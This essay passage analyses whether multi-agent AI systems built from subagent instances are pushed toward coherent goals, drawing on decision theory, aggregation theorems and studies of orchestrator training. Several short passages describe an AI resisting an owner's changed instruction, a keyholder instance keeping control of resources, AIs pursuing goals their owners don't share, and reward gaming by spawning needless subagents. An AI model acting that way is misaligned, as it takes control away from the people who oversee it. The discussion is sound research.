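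Averaging can even remove the discursive dilemma. If each yes vote on the payment provider counts as 100% and each no as 0%, the three instances average 67% that the code is ready, 67% that the service is stable and 33% that both are true. These probabilities are consistent, and the contradiction appears only if the system rounds each one to a yes or a no.

Averaging forecasts can still lose a belief that every forecaster shares. Suppose two forecasters agree that the failures of two servers are independent. One gives each server a 10% chance of failing, and so a 1% chance that both fail. The other gives each a 90% chance, and so an 81% chance that both fail. The averages are 50% for each server and 41% for both, but if the failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be 25%. No Dutch book is possible against the averages, but they imply that the failures are correlated, which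 neither forecaster believes.

It may be simpler to leave connected questions with one instance, which can avoid much of the problem if the orchestrator knows which questions are connected. When Kotawala had a model answer a set of related questions together, its mean squared error was 30% lower than when it answered them separately. Applying projection to the separate answers reduced the error by only 5.5%.

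*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers to the same question differ between attempts. It defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. The score is zero for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and high for one that picks a different wrong answer each time.

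On difficult science questions, averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but didn't change bias. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, for example, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.075 and its share to 43%. The remaining errors are more predictable because bias accounts for more of them.

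This kind of coherence does not protect against a Dutch book. A forecaster that always gives a program a 60% chance of shipping by Friday and a 60% chance of not shipping has no variance, but it still loses money every time. Kotawala's results also suggest that repeating the questions doesn't help much when forecasters divide them up. With a panel of three models, taking 32 answers per question instead of 8 left the residual almost unchanged, because the models' average answers differed.

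Averaging is also impractical for most actions. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't return to its starting point and try again. The web shop's system could average 32 estimates of whether a customer is honest, but it can't issue a refund 32 times to average the results.

### Groups that judge differently from their members

Groups of instances can also have different values from single instances. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good. Each model judged the dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds.

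All six models were more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, in groups than as single instances, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three. Human groups shift in a similar way. The models' acceptance of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several, did not change significantly.

The other changes differed between models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favorable to some actions with the worst overall outcomes, which a simple concern for the greater good can't explain.

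These results show that groups differ from single instances, but that difference isn't necessarily incoherence. A group that always accepts direct harm to save more people may be following one consistent set of values, even if each member would have followed a different set alone. Discussion may also have changed the copies' judgments, as it can change people's. To find incoherence, researchers would have to check whether a group's choices across related dilemmas are consistent. Keshmirian and colleagues measured how the ratings shifted, which isn't a test of consistency.

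The difference would become incoherence if one system used both sets of values for the same decision. Suppose a hospital's system must choose between two rules for assigning scarce beds. A single instance prefers the first rule, a pair of instances prefers the second, and either would spend $100 of the hospital's money to switch to the rule it prefers. If the hospital starts with the second rule, and a single instance decides one week and a pair decides the next, the hospital spends $200 to switch to the first rule and back again.

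The developer could prevent this by always sending the decision to a pair. The system would then be consistent, but tests of single instances would have predicted the wrong rule.

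## Whether coherence pressure acts on the whole system

A hospital that spends $200 to change its rule for scarce beds and then change it back has lost money to an inconsistency between instances. But the loss alone doesn't make its system more consistent. For coherence pressure to act on a whole system, four things have to be true:

1. Inconsistency between instances wastes something.
2. The loss falls on a common account, such as a budget, a score or an owner's goal.
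3. Some process responds to what happens to that account.
4. The response makes the whole system more coherent.

### Two prices for the same minute

Suppose the web shop has closed while it changes payment providers, and the owner wants it to reopen soon. Two jobs remain, to be done one after the other, and $10 is left for renting faster computers. Subagent A, which runs the tests, will pay up to $1 for each minute saved. Subagent B, which copies the customer records, will pay up to $10 a minute. A could save 8 minutes for $10, but declines because that is $1.25 a minute. B then spends the $10 to save 1 minute.

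The shop reopens 1 minute sooner, though the same $10 could have bought 8 minutes. Each subagent is consistent by itself, but no single value of a minute fits both choices. Declining A's offer makes sense only if a minute is worth at most $1.25, and accepting B's makes sense only if it is worth at least $10.

A money pump or a Dutch book needs someone to offer the right trades. Here the system emptied its budget by renting computers at ordinary prices, and nobody set out to exploit it. No instance has to last for this to happen, since the budget would be empty even if A ended before B started.

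Paying different prices isn't always wasteful. If the two jobs ran at the same time and B's took an hour longer, speeding up A's wouldn't help the shop reopen sooner, and B's purchase would be the right one. Conflicting beliefs can also be harmless. The website and app instances disagreed about whether the provider's service was working, but they were following the best policy available without a message. So the first premise holds only for some inconsistencies, such as those where moving money from one instance to another would get more of what both are trying to buy.

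The second premise depends on whether the same owner bears the losses and gets the gains. If A and B worked for two different shops with separate budgets, the same choices would waste nothing. One owner might be patient and the other in a hurry, and a minute saved at one shop is no use to the other.

### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI risk usually start from theorems instead of examples like this one. They often say that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy would. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that there is no such theorem.

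The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
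- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Losses are not part of the theorem. Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Connecting all four conditions to losses requires money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions.

Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent has a preferential gap if it prefers neither of two options and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. Suppose a system has a gap between a fast checkout and one that stores less customer data. It starts with the fast one, swaps it for the private one, and then pays $10 to swap back. Each swap was acceptable to the system, but it now has the same checkout it started with and $10 less.

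Yet its preferences didn't force it to make either swap. It could follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the fast checkout, it would refuse to pay $10 to get it back. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump used to argue for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. This assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backward from them. Such an agent avoids the losses without maximizing any expected utility.

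*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the most extensive case on the other side, in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for completeness and then uses completeness to argue for the other three conditions. If the first argument fails, the other three lose their support. *Absolutist AI* (2023) cites the same work for a weaker conclusion, that agents with incomplete preferences may follow dominated strategies, though nobody can show that they must. Even occasional losses seem enough to create pressure, as a defender can reply, but an agent under that pressure might learn Thornley's rule instead of completeness.

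The rule is harder to follow for a system of context-bound instances. If one instance gives up the fast checkout and then ends, the next sees only a private checkout and an acceptable offer. The rule protects the system only if instances record what they turn down and later instances read the record. With such a log, B would not have bought 1 minute for $10 after A declined 8 minutes for the same price. The system would have avoided that waste without settling on one value for a minute. If B's offer had come first, B would also have needed to know that A's was coming.

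### Who loses the bets

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to be exploitable when people prompt them in separate instances. Goldstein starts with a model that is unsure which of several sets of probabilities is right. The following case applies Goldstein's numbers to the day the web shop might reopen.

| Set of probabilities | Weight the model gives it | Monday | Tuesday | Either day |
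|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, one instance will answer 30% for Monday and another 40% for Tuesday, as in the first set. But a third instance, asked about either day, will answer 30%, because the second and third sets both give that figure and together have 60% of the weight. Suppose each instance bets at its own probability, using tickets that pay $100.

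| Instance | Reopens Monday | Reopens Tuesday | Reopens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a Monday ticket for $30 | +$70 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Buys a Tuesday ticket for $40 | −$40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| Sells an either-day ticket for $30 | −$70 | −$70 | +$30 |
| Total | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |

Preferences can fail in the same way. A model that is unsure which of several rankings is right can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, for the same reason that majority votes can form such a cycle.

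An owner who pays for all three bets loses $40 for certain. But if the instances are betting for three different people, each person has a bet that might win, and nobody is certain to lose. The shared weights cannot lose money. Goldstein's example therefore supports the first premise, but whether the second holds depends on whose money the instances are using.

Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid the trap within one conversation. If it can see that it has already answered 30% for one day and 40% for the other, it can answer 70% for one or the other. The model loses this consistency when the context ends, but a shared log of bets could preserve it if every instance read the log before betting. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. This would be harder to do to a system with such a log.

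The claim that models can never escape also seems too strong. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three sets and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent. Goldstein replies that models learn to predict varied text, and that training discourages them from putting all their probability on one answer. But a model that always gives its most probable answer would be consistent if it put more than half its probability on one consistent set of figures, and a model that reasons before answering might calculate the averages. Even if every instance remained exploitable, ordinary code could check the answers before the system placed any bets.

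### Where training changes the system

The third premise requires a process that responds to the loss. The most direct such process is training on the system's final result. In that case, the common account is a score, and training changes some of the system's weights to raise that score.

The way Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 shows how narrow the effect can be. While Moonshot trained the orchestrator, the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treated their reports as part of its surroundings. *Kimi K2.5* explains that a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all made mistakes. Freezing the subagents avoided having to divide the credit and made training more stable. The orchestrator's reward was

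r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator can otherwise end up doing everything itself. The second rewards assignments that subagents finish, because an orchestrator can otherwise start many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The last rewards the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fell to zero during training, so only the last term remained.

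Moonshot also limited critical steps, meaning the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents working in parallel take 4, 6 and 20, the total is 21 critical steps. Dividing the subagents' work evenly would reduce that to 11. This limit gives the orchestrator an incentive to treat the subagents' time as one shared resource. The resulting swarm correctly answered 78.4% of a set of hard web research questions, compared with 60.6% for a single agent.

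An orchestrator trained in this way could learn to tell every subagent what a minute is worth, but the subagents would learn nothing, even if their purchases often spoiled the result. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that if developers later use the updated weights for the subagents too, the orchestrator will be working with subagents it never trained with, because the changes that helped the model delegate will also have changed how it carries out assignments.

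*E³-Orch* (2026) also updates only the orchestrator, but its objective directly includes the cost of running the whole system. *From Delegation to Coordination* trains a single set of weights to act as both orchestrator and subagent. It credits the orchestrator for the overall result and uses a judge to estimate what each subagent contributed. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) gives a planner and an actor separate policies but the same task reward.

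Some methods reward parts of the system for different things. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) gives the main agent and its subagents separate objectives. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a coordinator shares weights with executors that plan parts of a trip, but the executors earn a local reward in addition to one for the whole trip. Because the reward is not fully shared, an executor can gain by improving its own part at the expense of the whole if the local reward is large enough.

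An instance trained on a shared score may still not learn what to pass on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works, 48 of which assign rewards or credit to some part of a system. Of these, 23 assign them to a whole agent and only 2 to a single message. A method that credits whole agents could lower subagent B's score after the refund failure without indicating that one line about the 180-day limit would have prevented it. The survey also found that public documents about OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code don't disclose whether the companies train their models to coordinate, so it is unclear whether this pressure exists in these two widely used systems.

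Training on a shared result can fit instances to each other even if they have different weights and no orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, a woodcutter, a miner and a smith, to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Before each turn the models submitted bids, and the highest bidder acted. When a reward arrived, the model that had just acted passed a fraction of it, equal to its winning bid, to the model that had acted before it. Suppose the woodcutter wins the first turn with a bid of 0.5, the miner wins the second with 0.5, and the smith wins the third with 0.8 and earns a reward of 10. The smith keeps 2 and passes back 8, the miner keeps 4 and passes back 4, and the woodcutter keeps 2. The last 2 disappear because no model acted before the woodcutter.

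Xu and colleagues trained the bidding by returning to a point where two models had bid to act, letting the runner-up act instead, and reinforcing whichever bid led to the higher total reward. In new game worlds, the group's average reward was 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation.

| What the group used | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained bidding and untrained actions | 15.4 |
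| Trained bidding only | 21.5 |
| Trained actions only | 27.2 |
| Trained bidding and trained actions | 41.5 |

Training both added 26.1 points, more than the 17.9-point sum of the two separate gains. This suggests that the models' skills and their division of labor had adapted to each other. But Xu and colleagues measured success, not consistency, and a group can improve at a task while some of its members' preferences still conflict.

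### Selection, redesign and review

Training isn't the only process that can respond to a loss. The others change different parts of the system.

| Process | What it responds to | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the system's result | A score for finished work | The orchestrator's weights, or weights that several instances share |
| Selection among systems | Money, customers or computing power | Which systems keep running |
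| Redesign by developers | Complaints, bills and test results | The connecting code, the standing instructions or the choice of models |
| The system's own review | Whatever the log records | The log, and through it later instances' assignments |

Selection can work without anyone understanding the inconsistency. If shops switch to a rival that reopens them sooner, fewer copies of the wasteful system will run. Redesign can be much quicker, because one developer who notices the two prices can send every purchase through the same function. But the developer has to know about the problem, and may never hear about a loss like the one over refunds.

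*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives four conditions for a system that reviews itself to become coherent. The system has to detect its inconsistency, the likely loss has to be large enough to merit attention, the loss has to motivate the system to fix the inconsistency, and the system has to be able to change its preferences.

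A reviewing instance can detect the two prices only if the log includes the offer that A declined, not just what the system bought. The reviewer also has to look at the choices together to see the waste, because each was acceptable to the subagent that made it. Similarly, an incoherent agent can treat its loss as a reason to change, or it can conclude that the loss must be fine because it approved of every step. The reviewer can't change the weights, but it can write a standing instruction to pay up to $4 a minute, which is enough if later instances read and follow it.

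AI Impacts notes that an entity's creators can make it more coherent instead. It is less clear that coherence gives them a separate reason to act, because they already want the system's preferences to match their own. The system then becomes coherent only to the extent that its creators or owners are. An owner who insists on paying $10 a minute in the morning and $1 in the afternoon will push the system toward doing the same.

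### Control of shared resources

Arbel and colleagues propose algorithmic corporations, which would combine selection with a motive for the AIs themselves, because the AIs would depend on the corporation's resources. An AI with the corporation's master key could spend the corporation's assets and issue limited permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100.

Suppose one instance of Claude must book a flight to Istanbul and another must book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key to the money, it can't be sure that the second won't spend it on the Copenhagen flight. It might at first let the second only look up transport to the airport, then give it more authority as trust grows. The second has reason to accept this arrangement, because it can't do anything without access to resources. If the keyholder misjudges and hands full control to a rival, both will rush to spend the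 money on their own goals until the corporation collapses.

The first two premises fit this case well, because all the instances depend on the same assets. The argument also includes two processes that respond to losses, the keyholder's caution and the corporation's failure. Both can work even if nobody retrains a model, because they change which AIs have authority and which corporations survive.

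But the argument assumes that the keyholder already has goals coherent enough to protect. It explains how one AI's goals could come to govern a corporation, but not how that AI became coherent. If the keyholder is a context-bound instance, it also has to hand the key to a successor. An instance that only wants the flight booked can do this easily, but one that wants to book the flight itself has a reason to keep the key.

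Selection may also be slow. Suppose two corporations each start with $1,000. One grows by 10% a month, and the other by 8% because its AIs make conflicting purchases. After two years they have about $9,850 and $6,340. Despite the waste, the second is more than six times its original size. It fails only if competition is strong enough to turn its disadvantage into losses. Many human companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other. Selection also produces steady improvement only if new corporations copy what worked in the survivors. Arbel and colleagues expect developers, users and the AIs to learn from failures, in which case the outcome depends partly on redesign.

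Where the argument succeeds, it applies mostly to the AIs at the top of the corporation. Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs with little authority may keep different goals, and suggest letting them use some of the corporation's resources as they like in return for their work. Shared goals also wouldn't guarantee consistent beliefs, since the web shop's refund failure could have happened even if all four instances had the same goals.

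Xu and colleagues' experiment offers only limited support. Their models bid against each other for turns and became better at working together, but the researchers designed the rewards and trained the bidding to raise the group's total reward. No model controlled money or computing power that it could have kept from the others.

### Other ways to respond to a loss

Even if a process responds to the loss, it may not make the whole more coherent, because the cheapest response is often to accept the waste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have large drawbacks and only limited benefits. Suppose it costs 50 cents in tokens to compare each purchase with all the others, and 1 purchase in 100 wastes $10. Each comparison saves only 10 cents on average, less than it costs, so a sensible owner would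 do without it. As models become cheaper, more comparisons will be worth making, but the purchases may also become more numerous and harder to compare.

Developers can also limit which decisions each instance makes. If only one subagent may spend money, two subagents can't use different prices. Cognition similarly let one instance make all the code changes while the others advised. This makes the whole system more consistent because fewer instances make its decisions, but it doesn't make any instance more coherent. In the extreme case, which Moonshot feared, an orchestrator learns to do everything itself.

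A response can also raise the score without improving the work. An orchestrator that earns points for starting subagents may needlessly start dozens, which can create more contradictions than it removes. Coherence arguments also assume that training rewards only outcomes, according to *Absolutist AI*. If developers also penalize certain actions whatever their results, training need not push the system toward maximizing expected value. A payment system might learn never to risk charging a customer twice, even when a tiny risk would save the owner a great deal of money.

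Correcting the instances' outputs doesn't change the instances themselves. A short program could collect both offers before anyone spent the $10, rank them by minutes saved per dollar and buy the 8 minutes. Subagent A would still act as if a minute were worth $1, and B as if it were worth $10. Kotawala's program for making forecasts consistent also corrects outputs without giving any forecaster new beliefs or goals. In both cases the whole system becomes more coherent, but only in the decisions that pass through the program. When the same subagents next choose between speed and security, nothing will reconcile their choices unless someone has added that decision to the code.

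People disagree about whether such partial repairs tend toward one fixed goal. The essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that they don't, because the values of intelligent systems are context-dependent influences that experience strengthens or weakens. One reader replied that an agent's values can stop interfering with each other without the agent becoming a utility maximizer overall. In the web shop, using the same price for a minute would end the subagents' conflict over the budget, but they could still handle risk differently in work that never overlaps.

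Another reader objected that anyone can deliberately build a system with a fixed goal by having a model propose plans and a program pick the highest-scoring one. An orchestrator that compares its subagents' proposals is already close to this design. Strong coherence is therefore possible, but someone would have to want it enough to build it, and losses from ordinary inconsistencies may not be reason enough.

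### Coherence and goals

Greater coherence doesn't logically require a system to pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Any behavior can count as coherent, because some utility function ranks the system's actual history above all others. AI Impacts takes this point from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, but argues that in practice coherence and goal-directedness probably increase together.

A system that corrects an inconsistency will probably end up much as it was before, with fewer conflicts. The web shop's system might settle on $4 a minute, but it is unlikely to start pursuing something unrelated to the shop. It will also waste less, and so pursue its existing aims more effectively. At $4 a minute, it buys the 8 minutes and declines the 1 minute. AI Impacts cautions that this pressure is of unknown strength and may often be too weak to matter.

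A system can become more effective in this way and still have no goal beyond its owner's. Suppose the owner decides halfway through the job that the shop can stay closed until Monday. If the system is coherently serving the owner, every subagent that learns of the decision will stop paying to save time. If the system has made speed its own goal, it will keep paying or try to stop the owner from changing the instruction. Both systems would have made the same consistent purchases before the decision, so a test of coherence alone couldn't distinguish them.

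Different responses to losses favor different kinds of system. Redesign by a developer who listens to the owner favors a system that stops when told, and so does training that penalizes ignoring a change of instructions. Training that rewards only speed may produce instances that keep pursuing speed after the owner stops caring about it. In the corporations that Arbel and colleagues describe, the AIs in charge protect the resources to serve their own goals, so the pressure there could make the whole system more coherent around goals the human owner doesn't share.

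## Subagents with different goals

Developers sometimes give instances different goals so that each looks after something the others might neglect. Suppose the web shop's system has a speed subagent, whose goal is a quick checkout, and a safety subagent, whose goal is to prevent fraud. A change to the shop goes live only if both approve it. This system has no single ranking of all possible checkouts, so it might seem easy to exploit.

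### Vetoes without a money pump

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza order only by unanimous agreement. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other cares only about getting mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, because they don't rank these two toppings against each other.

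The tenant paid $300 to move through three flats and end up back in the first because their preferences formed a cycle. A committee whose members can each veto a trade can't lose money this way, because each member approves a trade only if it leaves them no worse off. If a series of trades would leave the committee with less money and the same pizza it started with, a member who cared about the money would veto one of them.

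Wentworth also argues the converse, that if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes would have exactly those preferences. The smallest number of members such a committee can have is the order dimension of the preferences. It is two in the pizza example and one for a system with a complete ranking.

Wentworth's main real-world example is financial markets. They are hard to exploit, but what a market buys at given prices depends on how earlier trades have spread wealth among its traders. An AI system could have a similar hidden state. If the speed and safety subagents have separate budgets, the system might rent a faster server on Monday and refuse the same offer on Friday because the speed subagent has run out of money. A tester who saw only the offers and answers might call the system incoherent, although nobody could pump money out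 of it.

If Wentworth is right, pressure toward coherence could produce a committee of subagents instead of a single expected utility maximizer. Competition disadvantages systems that waste resources, but whether a system's preferences depend on its past doesn't usually matter to its competitors.

### An agreement made beforehand

A committee can avoid every money pump and still miss gains. For example, a developer might propose one change to the shop in the morning and another in the afternoon.

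| Change | Effect on the speed subagent's goal | Effect on the safety subagent's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Returning customers can pay with one click | +10 | −2 |
| Orders over $500 need a code sent to the customer's phone | −2 | +10 |
| Both | +8 | +8 |

The safety subagent vetoes one-click payment and the speed subagent vetoes phone codes, so neither gains anything. If they had agreed beforehand to accept both changes, each would be better off by 8.

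The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised this objection in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He distinguishes systems that can't be money-pumped from systems that also take every certain gain, and expects a market of sufficiently competent traders to be the second kind. This persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them by contract.

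In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they have anchovy as often as before. If each kind of swap then happens on 10 nights in 100, they have pepperoni on 10 more nights and mushroom on 10 fewer, which is better for both because each values pepperoni 1 point higher than mushroom.

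Wentworth and Lorell argue that if the members keep making such contracts until there is nothing left to gain, the system will act on a single utility function. They present this as a sketch of an argument and acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

In the web shop, the agreement needs three things:

- **Foresight.** The safety subagent has to expect that someone will propose phone codes. If the chance of that is *p*, its average result from the agreement is 10*p* − 2, which is a gain only if *p* is above 20%.
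- **Commitment.** By the afternoon, the speed subagent already has one-click payment and could save 2 points by vetoing phone codes. If the instance that made the agreement has ended, its successor may see only a proposal that costs 2 points.
- **Comparable stakes.** Each subagent's gain has to outweigh its loss. If phone codes brought the safety subagent only 1 point, accepting both changes would leave it 1 point worse off. Chance can sometimes solve this. If the system always accepted phone codes and accepted one-click payment with a 40% probability, the speed subagent would gain 2 points on average and the safety subagent 0.2.

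A shared log and common code can supply much of this. The log can record how often each kind of proposal has come up and preserve the agreement for later instances. The code can enforce the agreement by deploying the changes it covers without further approval. A developer can make the agreement binding with a few lines of code, whereas people usually need courts or reputations to bind them to their promises. The subagents may not have to negotiate at all. Wentworth and Lorell point out that members who consider only the current trade could still end up with complete preferences if a designer or a training process had adjusted those preferences in advance.

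Making sure that the subagents report their stakes honestly is harder. The safety subagent could get a better deal by claiming that it loses 9 points from one-click payment instead of 2. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, in general no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A developer who can read the subagents' instructions and scoring rules may be able to check their claims.

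The agreement also weakens the veto. A developer may have given the safety subagent a veto because some risks should never be traded for speed, but the agreement allows such trades whenever the safety subagent gets enough in return. Wentworth and Lorell see a similar problem with Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI agents easier to shut down.

### Adding up the goals

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what a group must be like if it is to have complete and consistent preferences of its own. The theorem has three conditions:

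- Every member's preferences over gambles fit expected utility.
- The group's preferences over the same gambles also fit expected utility.
- The group respects unanimity, so if every member prefers one option to another, the group does too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

The gambles have stated probabilities, which every member and the group accept. Under these conditions, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

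U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the web shop's system gave both goals a weight of 1, one-click payment and phone codes would each be worth 10 − 2 = 8. The system would accept each change separately, without having to foresee the other or remember a promise. This holds as long as neither weight is more than five times the other. If safety counted for more than five times as much as speed, the system would reject one-click payment.

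Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also assumes that the group's preferences fit expected utility theory, so it can't show that subagents will come to form such a group. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, consider groups with incomplete preferences and find that a set of weightings can replace a single one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study groups whose members sometimes reserve judgment, and again get weighted sums of the members' utilities.

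A veto committee is an extreme case of such a group, because a change must pass under every possible weighting, including those that count only one member. A system could use a narrower range, accepting a change only if it is an improvement whether safety counts for a third as much as speed, three times as much or anything in between. It would then accept both one-click payment and phone codes without settling on a single weighting. But it would still miss some gains. If one change gave the first subagent 10 points and took 4 from the second, and another change did the reverse, the system would reject both, although together they would give each subagent a net gain of 6.

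### When the subagents' probabilities differ

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply if the subagents disagree about probabilities. Suppose the system is considering a new payment library that is either light or thorough. The speed subagent is 90% sure that it is light, and the safety subagent is 90% sure that it is thorough.

| The library is | Effect on speed | Effect on safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
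| Light | +9 | −11 | −2 |
| Thorough | −11 | +9 | −2 |

Each subagent expects to gain 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7 by its own probabilities, so both approve the library. But a system that weights the two goals equally loses 2 whichever kind of library it is, so it should reject the library whatever probabilities it uses. The system can't both respect the subagents' unanimous preference and maximize the equally weighted sum.

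Other weights would solve this case but fail in others. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that form the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. It proves that if such a procedure adopts any belief that all members share and always satisfies the Pareto condition, it must take the group's beliefs from a single member.

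The economist Philippe Mongin proved related results in the 1990s. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) summarizes them as showing that the Pareto condition leads to a dictatorship if the members have different beliefs. Nakamura shows that the problem remains even if the members are unsure of their probabilities and consider some sets of probabilities more plausible than others. Unless they all consider the same set most plausible, the group has to ignore at least one member. This holds even if the difference is tiny, as long as each member cares about something that doesn't matter to the others.

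One response is that the group shouldn't always respect unanimity. Both subagents approve the library only because each expects to gain at the other's expense. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that if a group must respect unanimity only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities, it can use weighted averages of their probabilities and weighted sums of their values. With equal weights, the web shop's system could then reject the library.

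Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update its beliefs as a single rational agent would. Given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, the only rules that meet this requirement add up the members' values and combine their probabilities geometrically, by multiplying powers of the probabilities and rescaling the results. If two subagents put the chance of an attack at 1% and 5%, the equally weighted geometric combination is about 2.3%, while the ordinary average is 3%.

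### Influence that follows successful predictions

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, instead kept the full Pareto condition and stopped combining beliefs separately from values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the approach with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

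If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Critch and Russell prove that a robot that keeps the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed after it sees the cake can't give both an expected utility of 27.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that such a policy must evaluate each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs and must adjust the members' weights over time:

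current weight = starting weight × probability the member gave to what has happened so far

If the members have the same beliefs, their weights stay in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, the system gives more weight to the *goals* of members whose *predictions* were better.

This could be dangerous for the web shop. Suppose the subagents start with equal weights, and the speed subagent estimates a 1% chance of an attack each night while the safety subagent estimates 5%. After 100 nights without an attack, the speed subagent's goal has about 62 times as much weight as the safety subagent's, since (0.99/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62. An attack on the next night would reduce this ratio to about 12.

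The safety subagent could rationally have agreed to this at the start. By its own estimate, there was only a 0.6% chance of 100 quiet nights in a row, so it gave up little by agreeing to lose its influence in that case. But the shop's owner would have reason to object, because quiet nights are evidence that attacks are rare, not that fraud matters less when it happens.

The result also assumes that the system remembers everything it has observed. Context-bound instances could approximate this by logging the current weights and the relevant observations. Critch notes that in real negotiations, members may misreport their beliefs or goals, and they may do better by refusing to cooperate. They also have to bargain over the starting weights, since even a policy that serves only one member can be Pareto optimal.

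### Different priors or different information

Critch's result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Whether this is true of AI instances depends on why their probabilities differ. They may have different priors (the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence), or the same prior and different evidence.

Instances of one model have the same weights, so with the same context they should give the same probabilities, apart from chance. This suggests that their estimates usually differ only because they have seen different information. Suppose both subagents start with a 20% probability that the payment library has a security flaw. The safety subagent reads a warning that is four times as likely to appear if there is a flaw, which raises its estimate to 50%. The speed subagent sees test results that are three times as likely if there is no flaw, which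 lowers its estimate to about 8%. If the warning and the test results are independent evidence, an instance that sees both should estimate 25%.

Sharing the evidence would end this disagreement and allow the system to apply Harsanyi's weighted sum. Betting on the disagreement would be a mistake, because each subagent should treat the other's estimate as a sign of evidence it hasn't seen. Critch acknowledges this and suggests that a subagent might give up some influence in exchange for another's information. If sharing takes too many resources, the subagents can use the weighted sum as a common goal and choose the joint policy that best achieves it given their different information.

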